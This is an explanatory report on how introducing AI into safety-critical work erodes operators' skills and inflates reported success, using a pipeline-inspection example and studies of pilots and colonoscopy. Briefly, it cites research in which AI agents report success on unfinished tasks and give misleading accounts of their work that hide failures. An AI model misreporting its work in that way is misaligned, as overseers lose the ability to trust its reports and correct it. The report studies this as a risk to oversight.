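# Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI into Safety-Critical Operations: Loss of Operator Skill and Overreported Success

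## Safety-critical operations, AI deployment modes and the two effects

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in *safety-critical* work, where an error or a missed problem can kill or injure people or cause major damage. AI software looks for faults in drone pictures of bridges and cranes, steers vehicles in quarries and monitors fairground rides for failing parts. The aim is usually to make the work faster, cheaper or safer, and AI may well do so, but it can also have two side effects. The people who must run the operation without the AI, or check its work, can lose the skill to do so. The reports that the AI produces, or that managers build on its output, can also overstate the operation's success.

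The loss of skill takes two forms. *Deskilling* is a decline in a person's unaided performance after the AI has taken over work they used to practise. An *unformed skill* is one that a newcomer never acquires because the AI did the work they would have learned it from. The other effect, *overreporting*, occurs when reports or statistics show more success than independent checks of the outcome would support. Both effects can arise even when the AI system performs exactly as promised, so testing the AI by itself will not find them.

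### Hazards and hazard analysis

A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with particular conditions around it, leads to a loss. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) lists current uses of AI, including a system that stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry while a worker is in the danger zone. Here, the loss to avoid is a crushed worker. The hazard is the state in which the lift is free to move while someone stands within its reach, and it leads to a loss if the driver presses the button at that moment. Most of the time the driver doesn't, so a crew can go through the hazard many times without an injury, and an accident-free record is poor evidence of how often the hazard occurs.

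*Hazard analysis* is a structured search for hazards, their causes and the controls against them. For the lorry, an analyst would ask how the lift could be live with someone behind it. The camera lens might be dirty, or a worker might be crouching outside the camera's view. The crew might also have become less careful, which an analyst who looks only at the equipment will miss. Before the camera was installed, the driver checked the mirror and the loader shouted. After a year in which the lift has always stopped by itself, both may do so less, and they may then fail to notice someone behind the lift when the camera fails. If the depot measures safety by counting how often the system stopped the lift, the count will leave out the times when the system should have stopped it and did not.

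### Bainbridge's argument

Concern about operators' skill long predates current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens when engineers automate an industrial process or a flight deck but keep a person there for emergencies. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Her main example is that more advanced automation can make the human contribution more crucial.

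The argument begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to take them out of the system, but can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hard ones and which nobody chose with a person's abilities in mind. These are generally monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires physical skills that decline without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas under an inexperienced operator it swings around the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like an inexperienced operator. By the time he takes over, something has probably gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so he needs more skill than usual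 even though his skills have declined.

Knowledge also deteriorates without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that people would retain much from classroom teaching without practice. She observed that the automated plants of her day were monitored by former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time.

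AI has renewed the concern about the next generation of operators. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI. Several worried about how pilots and controllers would develop and keep their skills in a job made up of monitoring and handling abnormal events. One pointed out that new pilots now learn as first officers beside a captain, but in a single-pilot cockpit they would have to be at a captain's level from the start.

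Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, though it looks like the easier task. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. A more fundamental problem is that the company asks operators to judge the decisions of a computer it installed because the computer makes those decisions better than they do. Operators cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time, so they can at most check whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why their judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decision.

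The paper notes that automatic control can camouflage a failure. The controller compensates for a growing fault, so the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control. This can lead to overreported success, because the operator's records look good while the plant is getting worse.

Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

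The paper's argument is a few pages long and draws on other people's experiments and on experience in process control. It gives no estimate of how much skill people lose or how fast, which would have to be measured. Some of its points also apply better than others to AI that reads images. An inspector looking at a photograph isn't controlling a moving process, so fine timing hardly matters and he doesn't need to keep a mental picture of a changing situation. He can study the photograph for as long as he likes, which makes checking the AI's judgement less hopeless than checking a fast controller. The points about long-term knowledge apply best, because recognising a rare kind of crack depends on having seen such cracks fairly recently and having found out afterwards which calls were right.

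### Five deployment modes

How strongly Bainbridge's argument applies depends on how much of the work the AI has taken over. A *deployment mode* is the division of work between AI and people at a given time, including who acts, who checks and who takes over. Five modes cover most cases. In *shadow mode* the AI runs on live data, but the people doing the work do not see its output. In *advisory mode* people do the whole task and can see the AI's suggestions. In *approval mode* the AI proposes actions and a person accepts or rejects them. In *autonomous mode* the AI acts by itself and people step in only for exceptions. In *AI-off mode* people work without the AI because it has failed, managers have withdrawn it, or conditions have moved outside its limits.

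| Mode | Who acts | Who checks | Who takes over if the AI fails | Who writes the record of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | People, without seeing the AI's output | Evaluators, who compare the AI's output with the outcome afterwards | Nobody needs to; people are already doing the work | People |
| Advisory | People, with the AI's suggestions in view | The same people, as they work | The same people, who carry on without suggestions | People, though the suggestions may have shaped what they write |
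| Approval | The AI selects or proposes; a person accepts or rejects | The approver, for the items that the AI puts forward | The approver or a colleague, who must go back to the whole task | Often the AI's software, with the approver's decision attached |
| Autonomous | The AI | Alarms, and people who sample the results later, if anyone does | People on call, who may be busy with other work | Usually the AI or its software |
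| AI-off | People | Other people, or instruments that do not rely on the AI | Nobody; these people are the fallback | People |

Deployment plans can easily omit the last column, because they tend to cover decisions and leave the paperwork to the software. As a deployment moves down the table from shadow to autonomous mode, people hand over the action and, often without explicitly deciding to, the reporting of its outcome. The table includes AI-off mode because people will need to work in it at some point, perhaps at short notice.

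A single operation can use several modes at once, and the documented mode may differ from the one used in practice. If an approver accepts every proposal without reading it, the operation is running in autonomous mode, even if the procedure requires human approval.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scale for the same division of work, which corresponds only roughly to the five modes. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA split three levels of AI into six sublevels, from 1A to 3B. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, also describes a Level 0 below them.

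| EASA level | What the AI and the person do | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Shadow |
| 1A | The AI augments the person, who decides and acts | Advisory |
| 1B | The AI helps the person select decisions and actions; the person still decides and acts | Advisory, or approval if the person carries out what he accepts |
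| 2A | Cooperation: the AI can select and carry out actions under the person's full oversight, and the person can override it at any time | Approval, if the AI carries out what the person accepts |
| 2B | Collaboration, with the same oversight and override | Between approval and autonomous |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person safeguards it from a distance | Autonomous |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision | Autonomous, with nobody on call |

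AI-off mode has no counterpart among the levels, since every level describes a system with the AI running. Shadow mode fits Level 0 only loosely, because Level 0 describes what a system is for, while shadow mode is often a trial of a system that its owners mean to use at a higher level. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of EASA's newest draft, the agency now provides for such "shadow operations" to gather real-world data.

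That draft, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, came out in June 2026. It adds guidance for Level 3, where the human end user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and in September the agency was still calling it a proposal. Hayes and Skogstad reproduce EASA's 2023 wording of the top level, which separated 3A from 3B by whether a human could override the system, whereas the 2024 version separates them by whether a human supervises it.

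### The pipeline example

A fictional pipeline company serves as a running example. Its ten inspectors read 10,000 images of pipe a year, and 200 of the images show a real defect. The company buys an AI system that flags 400 images, including 160 of the 200 with defects. It misses the other 40.

| | Real defect | No defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the image | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| AI does not flag it | 40 | 9,560 | 9,600 |
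| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The AI's *sensitivity*, the share of real problems that it detects, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Of its flags, 40% are right.

In shadow mode, the inspectors read all 10,000 images as before, and the AI writes its flags to a file they do not see. In advisory mode, they still read every image, with the AI's marks on it, so an alert inspector can catch any of the 40 defects the AI missed. In approval mode, they see only the 400 flagged images and confirm or reject each flag. In autonomous mode, the AI would order the excavations itself and pass on only the images it could not classify. If the AI then fails, or the company changes to a camera the AI was not built for, the inspectors must again read all 10,000 images without help.

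The move from advisory to approval mode changes the job more than it may seem to. Suppose the inspectors share the images equally, with one person reading each image. An inspector then reads 1,000 images a year in advisory mode, 20 of which show a defect, and 40 in approval mode, 16 of which show one. He meets almost as many defects as before, but he no longer searches for them among hundreds of clean images. He also never sees the kinds of defect that the AI tends to miss, which are the ones the company would most need him to find. If the AI goes down, he suddenly has to read 25 times as many images.

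The 40 missed defects are among the 9,600 images that nobody opens, about one in every 240. On EASA's scale, the AI's handling of the 400 flagged images is at about Level 1B, because a person decides on each one. For the other 9,600, the AI has in effect decided "no defect" and nobody supervises that decision, which is closer to Level 3B. If a manager tells a regulator that a human approves the AI's findings, that is true only of the flagged images, which are 4% of the total.

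### Why the two effects need one analysis

In most companies, whoever runs training would handle loss of skill, and whoever runs data quality or audit would handle misleading figures. This split is a problem because each effect weakens the usual safeguard against the other.

Someone who knows the work can recognise a false or overly favourable report. An inspector who has read images of a river crossing for ten years will question a summary that calls the crossing free of corrosion, but a successor who has seen only flagged images does not know the crossing well enough to do so. This difference matters more as AI systems come to write the summaries, since some report success on tasks they have not completed.

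Conversely, a flattering report makes lost skill hard to see. Suppose that after some years in approval mode the pipeline inspectors have become worse at judging images, and wrongly reject 30 of the AI's 160 correct flags. The company now records 130 confirmed defects and 270 false alarms. The pipeline actually has 200 defects, so 70 go unrepaired. The company can truthfully state in its annual report that inspectors reviewed every flagged image and that crews repaired every confirmed defect. The report gives no sign that the inspectors have become worse, and the AI appears to raise more false alarms than before. The natural response is to make the AI flag fewer images, which would probably leave still more defects unflagged.

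Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect the two effects in AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. They argue that overseeing such systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, and with long use their own skill at the work declines. They also cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what they had done, including reports that concealed failures. An overseer with weakened skills then has to decide on approvals using an unreliable account of the agent's work. Their position paper draws on existing studies and reports no new measurements, and they call the evidence that Bainbridge's irony applies to agents "emerging". Much of what they cite on agents concerns programmers, who can usually undo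 a mistake more easily than a pipeline crew can.

The two effects can occur separately, which is a reason to measure them separately. Inspectors in shadow mode keep all their practice even if a vendor reports inflated results for the AI, and a company with scrupulous records can still have inspectors who could not work without the AI. But whoever plans either check has to know the state of both the inspectors' skills and the records, because testing the inspectors requires images whose true state the company knows from a source other than the AI's own records, and auditing the records requires people who can still read an image unaided.

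### What regulators have recognised

The bin lift example comes from a study by Chambers and colleagues, who work mostly in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's regulator for workplace health and safety. They collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors from HSE staff and an anonymous survey, run mainly on LinkedIn from August to November 2024. Respondents named over-reliance on AI as one of the risks. Chambers and colleagues describe it as a chain in which workers become less vigilant, trust the output too much and lose safety-critical expertise.

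The most common specific use they found, at about a quarter of all entries, was writing health and safety documents such as risk assessments. Drone inspections made up another 6%. They single out document writing because people who let an AI draft their risk assessments may lose the ability to assess risk. This is a problem for hazard analysis, because the people who should look for skill loss may be losing the skill they need to do it.

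One sample entry is also relevant to overreporting. A respondent described a language model that writes safety documents with more than 90% accuracy, but the field for how the organisation assures itself of this reads "N/A". The respondent added that managers review every document and that the organisation uses the tool only for low-risk tasks, but the entry gives no basis for the 90% figure.

The study surveyed people in industry about what they thought the risks were and did not measure harm. The researchers do not say how many respondents mentioned deskilling. They note that the respondents selected themselves, differed widely in their knowledge of AI and were not a statistically representative sample of the regulated sectors. The paper's views are the researchers' own and not necessarily HSE policy.

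The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries, raises the same concern in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes such as dams and water treatment. Under "AI Dependency", the guidance's table of risks lists two consequences of over-reliance. Operators can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and they can lose the skills to run equipment manually or without the AI. In the pipeline example, the first consequence corresponds to the 40 missed defects and the second to the AI-off mode.

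The brief entry on AI dependency lists only two, fairly mild impacts, dependence on technology and more complex troubleshooting, while several neighbouring entries, including the one on false alarms, list risks to functional safety. For remedies, CISA and its partners refer the reader to the part of the guidance on educating personnel. Education will help operators who do not know the AI's limits, but by Bainbridge's reasoning it will do less for an operator who knows them well and has not run the equipment by hand for three years.

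The foreword to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) identifies changes to pilot tasks and qualifications as a source of new risk. EASA warns in its September paper that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also proposes that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people verify its outputs fully and independently, but should be qualified if an organisation relies on its outputs without such verification. A company that uses this exemption depends on its verifiers' skill, and would need to show from time to time that they can still tell a wrong output from a right one.

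## How operators lose skill when AI takes over part of the work

A company has to decide which skills it needs before it can tell whether it is losing them. People can lose one ability and keep another, so asking "can our inspectors still do the job?" is too broad to be useful. A workable list of skills has at least five entries.

The most obvious skill is doing the task unaided, which for a pipeline inspector means finding a defect in an image that nobody has marked. Noticing that the AI is wrong takes the same knowledge and a readiness to doubt a result that looks finished. Diagnosing a fault means working out why the results are wrong, for example because a new pipe coating causes the AI to make errors. Taking over under time pressure means doing all of this quickly, and the operator may have been doing something else a minute earlier. Training newcomers requires people who can both do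 the work and explain it.

For each skill, the company records how often people practise it, how fast it fades without practice, and what happens if someone needs it and lacks it. The frequency of practice should come from work logs and be counted per person, since 400 flagged images a year shared among ten inspectors gives each an average of only 40. How fast the skill fades is the hardest entry to fill in, and it depends on how the skill is lost.

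### Effects that appear at once

Staff may perform worse as soon as an AI system goes live, before they lose any skill, because attention drifts when a machine is doing the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, measured this in a flight simulator. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked airline pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something unrelated. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot flying, and 6.9% of the time when the same pilots flew by hand without automatic guidance. Skill loss can't explain the difference, because each pilot flew both ways within a few hours. Designers meant cockpit automation to give pilots time to think ahead, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a companion study found that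 pilots' minds sometimes wandered in uneventful periods instead.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, can also develop quickly. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. They cite research in which untrained drivers misused or misunderstood driver-assistance systems after only a few encounters. Even Tesla's then president, after testing the company's Autopilot in 2016, wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

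Automation bias has causes other than inattention. Kahn and colleagues also describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people who trusted the system had plenty of time to consider the substantial evidence against it.

An inspector at the pipeline company makes an error of commission if he confirms a false flag and a crew digs up sound pipe. He makes an error of omission if he misses a defect because the AI did not flag it. He can avoid this in advisory mode by looking carefully at the images, but not in approval mode, where he never opens an image the AI has not flagged.

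Both effects should largely disappear when people go back to working without the AI, if they have not yet lost any skill. But the effects also make a slower loss of skill more likely. A pilot who stops following what the navigation computer does is no longer practicing navigation, even though he is sitting in front of the computer.

### Skill decay over months and years

Psychologists have studied how skills fade with disuse for about a century, usually by training people, leaving them without practice and testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from such studies. It measured each loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d*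 of −1 means that the average person has dropped to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training. The average *d* was −0.95.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
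| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The paper's abstract gives a loss of 1.4 after more than a year, but the detailed results give 1.27, based on three results. The losses also do not rise steadily over time, probably in part because each row covers different tasks. The table is good evidence that people lose skill without practice, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much they will have lost by a given date.

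The average loss was also larger for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, than for physical tasks (1.15 against 0.75). Accuracy fell by 1.00, but speed by only 0.32. People did much worse when the test conditions differed from those of the training (a loss of 2.07, against 0.94 under similar conditions), though the larger figure is based on only four results. If this difference holds up, inspectors who practise only on images with the AI's marks are likely to do worse when they must read unmarked ones.

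*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and it treats time as a continuous quantity. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Since accuracy declined faster than speed in both meta-analyses, someone who returns to a task after a long gap may work at nearly their old pace while making more mistakes, which a supervisor who watches only output per hour would not notice.

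Emergency skills can fade especially badly because people rarely use them. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support test two years after first qualifying in those skills.

The figure "half gone in 6.5 months" does not apply to the pipeline company's list, because the 2025 meta-analysis covers only skills with a motor component, and reading an image has almost none. Arthur and colleagues included cognitive tasks, but 88% of their results came from laboratories, and perceptual skill, the ability to tell things apart by how they look, was not a main focus. They also included only people who had stopped practising altogether, whereas inspectors in approval mode still get some practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists occasional practice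 as a possible influence on the rate of decay but does not settle how much it helps.

It is unclear whether people retain fixed procedures, such as preflight checks, better than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that they did, but suspected that an uneven mix of studies had produced this result. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found that people retained open-ended tasks better. Both meta-analyses linked greater mental demands to greater skill decay.

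### The airline pilots

Unlike people who have stopped working, operators who use automation every day still watch the task and can sometimes do it by hand. Casner and colleagues tested whether that is enough to maintain their skills. Their volunteers were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each flew a simulator for about five hours while the researchers varied the automation and scored the flying. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out problems.

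The pilots could still fly by hand. On arrival, without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities, from their altitude 5 times and from their speed 7 times. With the autopilot, the counts were 0, 1 and 4, but the differences were not statistically significant. Yet only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised flying this way at least sometimes. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

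Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All had trained on beacons early in their careers and none still practised with them. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment, so they had not forgotten how to use it. Their difficulty was in keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next:

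- four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart;
- seven were two nautical miles or more out at the point where they should have abandoned the landing;
- three descended below the minimum permitted altitude;
- six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot made no error on any part of the exercise.

The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Twelve left their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters, which were working. When every airspeed display gave a false reading, all 16 again noticed a problem, but 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off four times or more. These results are a good reason to list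 noticing a problem and diagnosing it as separate skills. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest this may be because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

Casner explained the contrast to Inside Science by comparing hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bicycle, which people learn by repetition and tend to keep. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation. In the study, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep the skill if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study had 16 pilots and did not test the effect of attention experimentally, so the pilots whose minds wandered more may have been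 weaker navigators to begin with.

The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with a group that had flown without automation, so it found weak skills but could not show that they had declined. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure a decline, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

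Hand-flying skill does erode somewhat. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with the result from Casner and colleagues, who counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, such as 300 feet of altitude, while *Flying the Needles* averaged the deviations. The finding about experience matters more to a manager, because it means that twenty years in the job is not a reason to exempt someone from practice.

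### Newcomers and teachers

All these pilots had learned to fly and navigate by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying depends on this early training and may not hold if airlines cut it back. Operators who start after AI is introduced have no earlier skill to rely on.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers at the French grid operator RTE, describes new operators as reasoning slowly and deliberately, focusing so narrowly on the problem that they can miss new information. With training and feedback, they learn to recognise situations at a glance and can then decide in time. An AI that supplies the answer gives newcomers a good decision, but they miss the practice and correction that would have taught them to make it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues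 make the same point about AI agents, and add that experienced users also over-rely on AI just outside their own field, as when a programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

The loss of staff and teachers is the slowest mechanism and the easiest to foresee, because it follows from staffing decisions. In approval mode, people at the pipeline company read only 400 images a year, less than half of what one inspector used to handle. Few companies would keep ten inspectors for that. They might move some to other work and not replace those who retire, and each decision would be reasonable at the time. But the remaining inspectors could not read 10,000 images if the AI failed, and once the last person who learned the work without AI has left, nobody in the company can teach it. Refresher training can address one inspector's loss of skill, but a company without teachers has to bring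 in the knowledge from outside, where it may no longer exist either.

### From autopilots to AI

The results on cognitive skill are likely to apply best to AI, because companies mostly buy it to recognise, judge and decide, and these skills faded fastest. Marot and colleagues considered over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. They worried that operators with deep knowledge of their part of the grid would gradually lose it if a system gave them persuasive recommendations. However, they were writing about the design of a future assistant and did not measure any loss of skill.

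In some respects AI could be worse than an autopilot. The pilots in the simulator normally had a system that announced instrument failures, and they got into trouble when the researchers switched it off. An AI that overlooks a crack raises no alarm, so the inspector never has such a warning. Pilots also work under rules about recent experience, and many occupations now adopting AI have nothing similar. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who hasn't flown for six months may no longer fly on instruments. Mitchell and colleagues report that AI agents can also produce plans and intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, and that some experienced developers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

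In one respect, AI may also erode skill less than an autopilot does. An autopilot seldom fails, so pilots get almost no practice at catching its errors. The pipeline AI raises 240 false flags a year, and each gives an inspector a chance to disagree. The net effect of these differences has to be measured, and researchers have begun to do so in medicine. Sellen and Horvitz (2023) compare AI with aviation automation at length in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, but still write that "we understand very little" about how handing work to AI will affect people's cognitive skills.

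### The pipeline inspectors

For each of the ten pipeline inspectors, the move to approval mode changes a year's practice as follows.

| One inspector, one year | Before the AI | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images read | 1,000 | 40 |
| Images with a real defect | 20 | 16 |
| Clean images | 980 | 24 |
| Share of images with a defect | 2% | 40% |
| Defects of the kind that the AI misses | 4 | 0 |

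The inspector has lost nearly all of his practice in searching, but a manager who counts only defects would conclude that he has kept 80% of his practice. He now sees an image about every nine days, and two in five show a defect. If he goes back to reading every image, only one in fifty will show a defect, and he will have to adjust both how he searches and how often he expects to find one.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem, because more years in the job will not fix it. A newcomer working in approval mode would need 25 years to read as many images as his predecessor read in the first year, and would still not have seen any defects of the kind the AI misses.

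The company could give all 400 images to one inspector. He would see 160 defects a year, eight times as many as before, and might become very good at judging flags. But the other nine would get no practice, and if the AI failed, he would need ten years to inspect one year's images at the old pace. With these numbers, the company's list might read as follows. The entries on fading are judgements based on research on other tasks, so the company would have to check them by testing its own people.

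| Skill | Practice per inspector in approval mode | How fast it fades | If it is missing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading images unaided | 40 images a year, all preselected | Probably over months | Defects go unrepaired while the AI is off |
| Noticing that the AI is wrong | 24 false flags a year; missed defects, never | Attention can slip at once, knowledge probably over months | The AI's errors become the company's errors |
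| Diagnosing a fault | Only when something goes wrong | Probably over months, and routine training may not preserve it | The company keeps using a faulty AI, or blames the wrong part |
| Taking over under time pressure | None, unless the AI fails | Probably over months, and sooner if staff leave | A backlog builds up on the most urgent sections of pipe |
| Training newcomers | Only when the company recruits | Over years, then suddenly when the last teacher leaves | The company cannot rebuild the team |

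### Skills that can be given up

Operators can lose some skills without making operations less safe. People have stopped doing many things by hand because machines do them better, and time spent preserving a useless skill could be spent on a useful one. Sellen and Horvitz acknowledge that a shallow understanding of the work "may not matter for some kinds of tasks". Even for the airline pilots, one could argue that being clumsy with radio beacons may not matter much if flight management computers almost never fail.

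The company can settle such cases by asking whether anyone still needs the skill in any deployment mode, including AI-off mode. Suppose the pipeline inspectors used to convert the camera's distance counter reading into a map position by hand, and separate software now does this. If the software keeps running when the AI is down, and someone would notice a wrong position before digging began, nobody needs the skill in any mode and the company can let it go.

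Reading images unaided fails the test, because people must do it whenever the AI is off. The company could try to avoid this by stopping inspection until the AI is back. That is a legitimate plan if the pipe can safely wait, which an engineer would have to establish for the longest outage the company considers credible. The company could also hire an outside firm to read the images during an outage. It would then depend on that firm's inspectors having the skill, and should find out whether they have been relying on the same AI.

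People can easily overlook a skill that they no longer use to do the work but still use to check it. When a flight computer works out where the descent should begin, the crew is expected to make its own rough calculation. The crew can fly the aircraft without the rough figure, but needs it to discover when the computer is wrong. In the pipeline case, even if the AI never failed outright, the company would need someone who could read an unmarked image to find out how many defects the AI was missing.

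## Measuring whether people can still do the work and check the AI

The pipeline company's list of skills still contains guesses about how fast each one fades. To replace those guesses with data, the company has to measure three things separately. *Aided performance* is how well people do with the AI running normally. *Unaided performance* is how well they do without it. *Error-catching* is how often they reach the right answer when the AI has given a wrong one. Most companies already have figures for aided performance from everyday work, and managers may be tempted to treat them as evidence about the other two.

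The number of defects that the AI and the inspectors find together doesn't show how many the inspectors would find with the AI switched off. Suppose the company runs the AI in advisory mode, and it marks 160 of the 200 defects. The inspectors find 20 of the 40 it missed, for a total of 180. A few years later, the vendor has improved the AI, which now marks 175, and the inspectors find 5 of the remaining 25. The total is still 180, but the inspectors now catch a fifth of the AI's misses instead of half. The 25 remaining defects may be harder to see than the original 40, so the company can't tell whether its inspectors have become worse until it tests them on comparable images.

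The same gap appears in experiments. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. Their results in the middle phase systematically overestimated how well they later did alone. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking, but people chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers asking more often may explain part of the difference.

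An AI's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide even to how well people perform with its help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. The doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Unaided performance in two colonoscopy studies

The best-known measurement of how well working professionals perform without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination,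 so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, 1,443 in all. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors use this rate as a stand-in for the cancers they prevent. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of procedures with a find divided by the number without, and the odds ratio is the later odds divided by the earlier odds. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, this ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change.

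The study did not randomly assign doctors to centres with AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 procedures in the second period compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect detection considerably.

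Another result in the paper makes it harder to dismiss differences between the patients in the two periods as an explanation. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, less than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Either their own searching had worsened by more than the software could make up for, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it does not show which explanation is right.

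The AI's apparent effect depends on the baseline. Comparing only the AI days with the non-AI days in early 2022 suggests that the AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, but detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than in the previous autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials of the software may have had good results partly because the control groups' unaided performance had already declined. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI beforehand.

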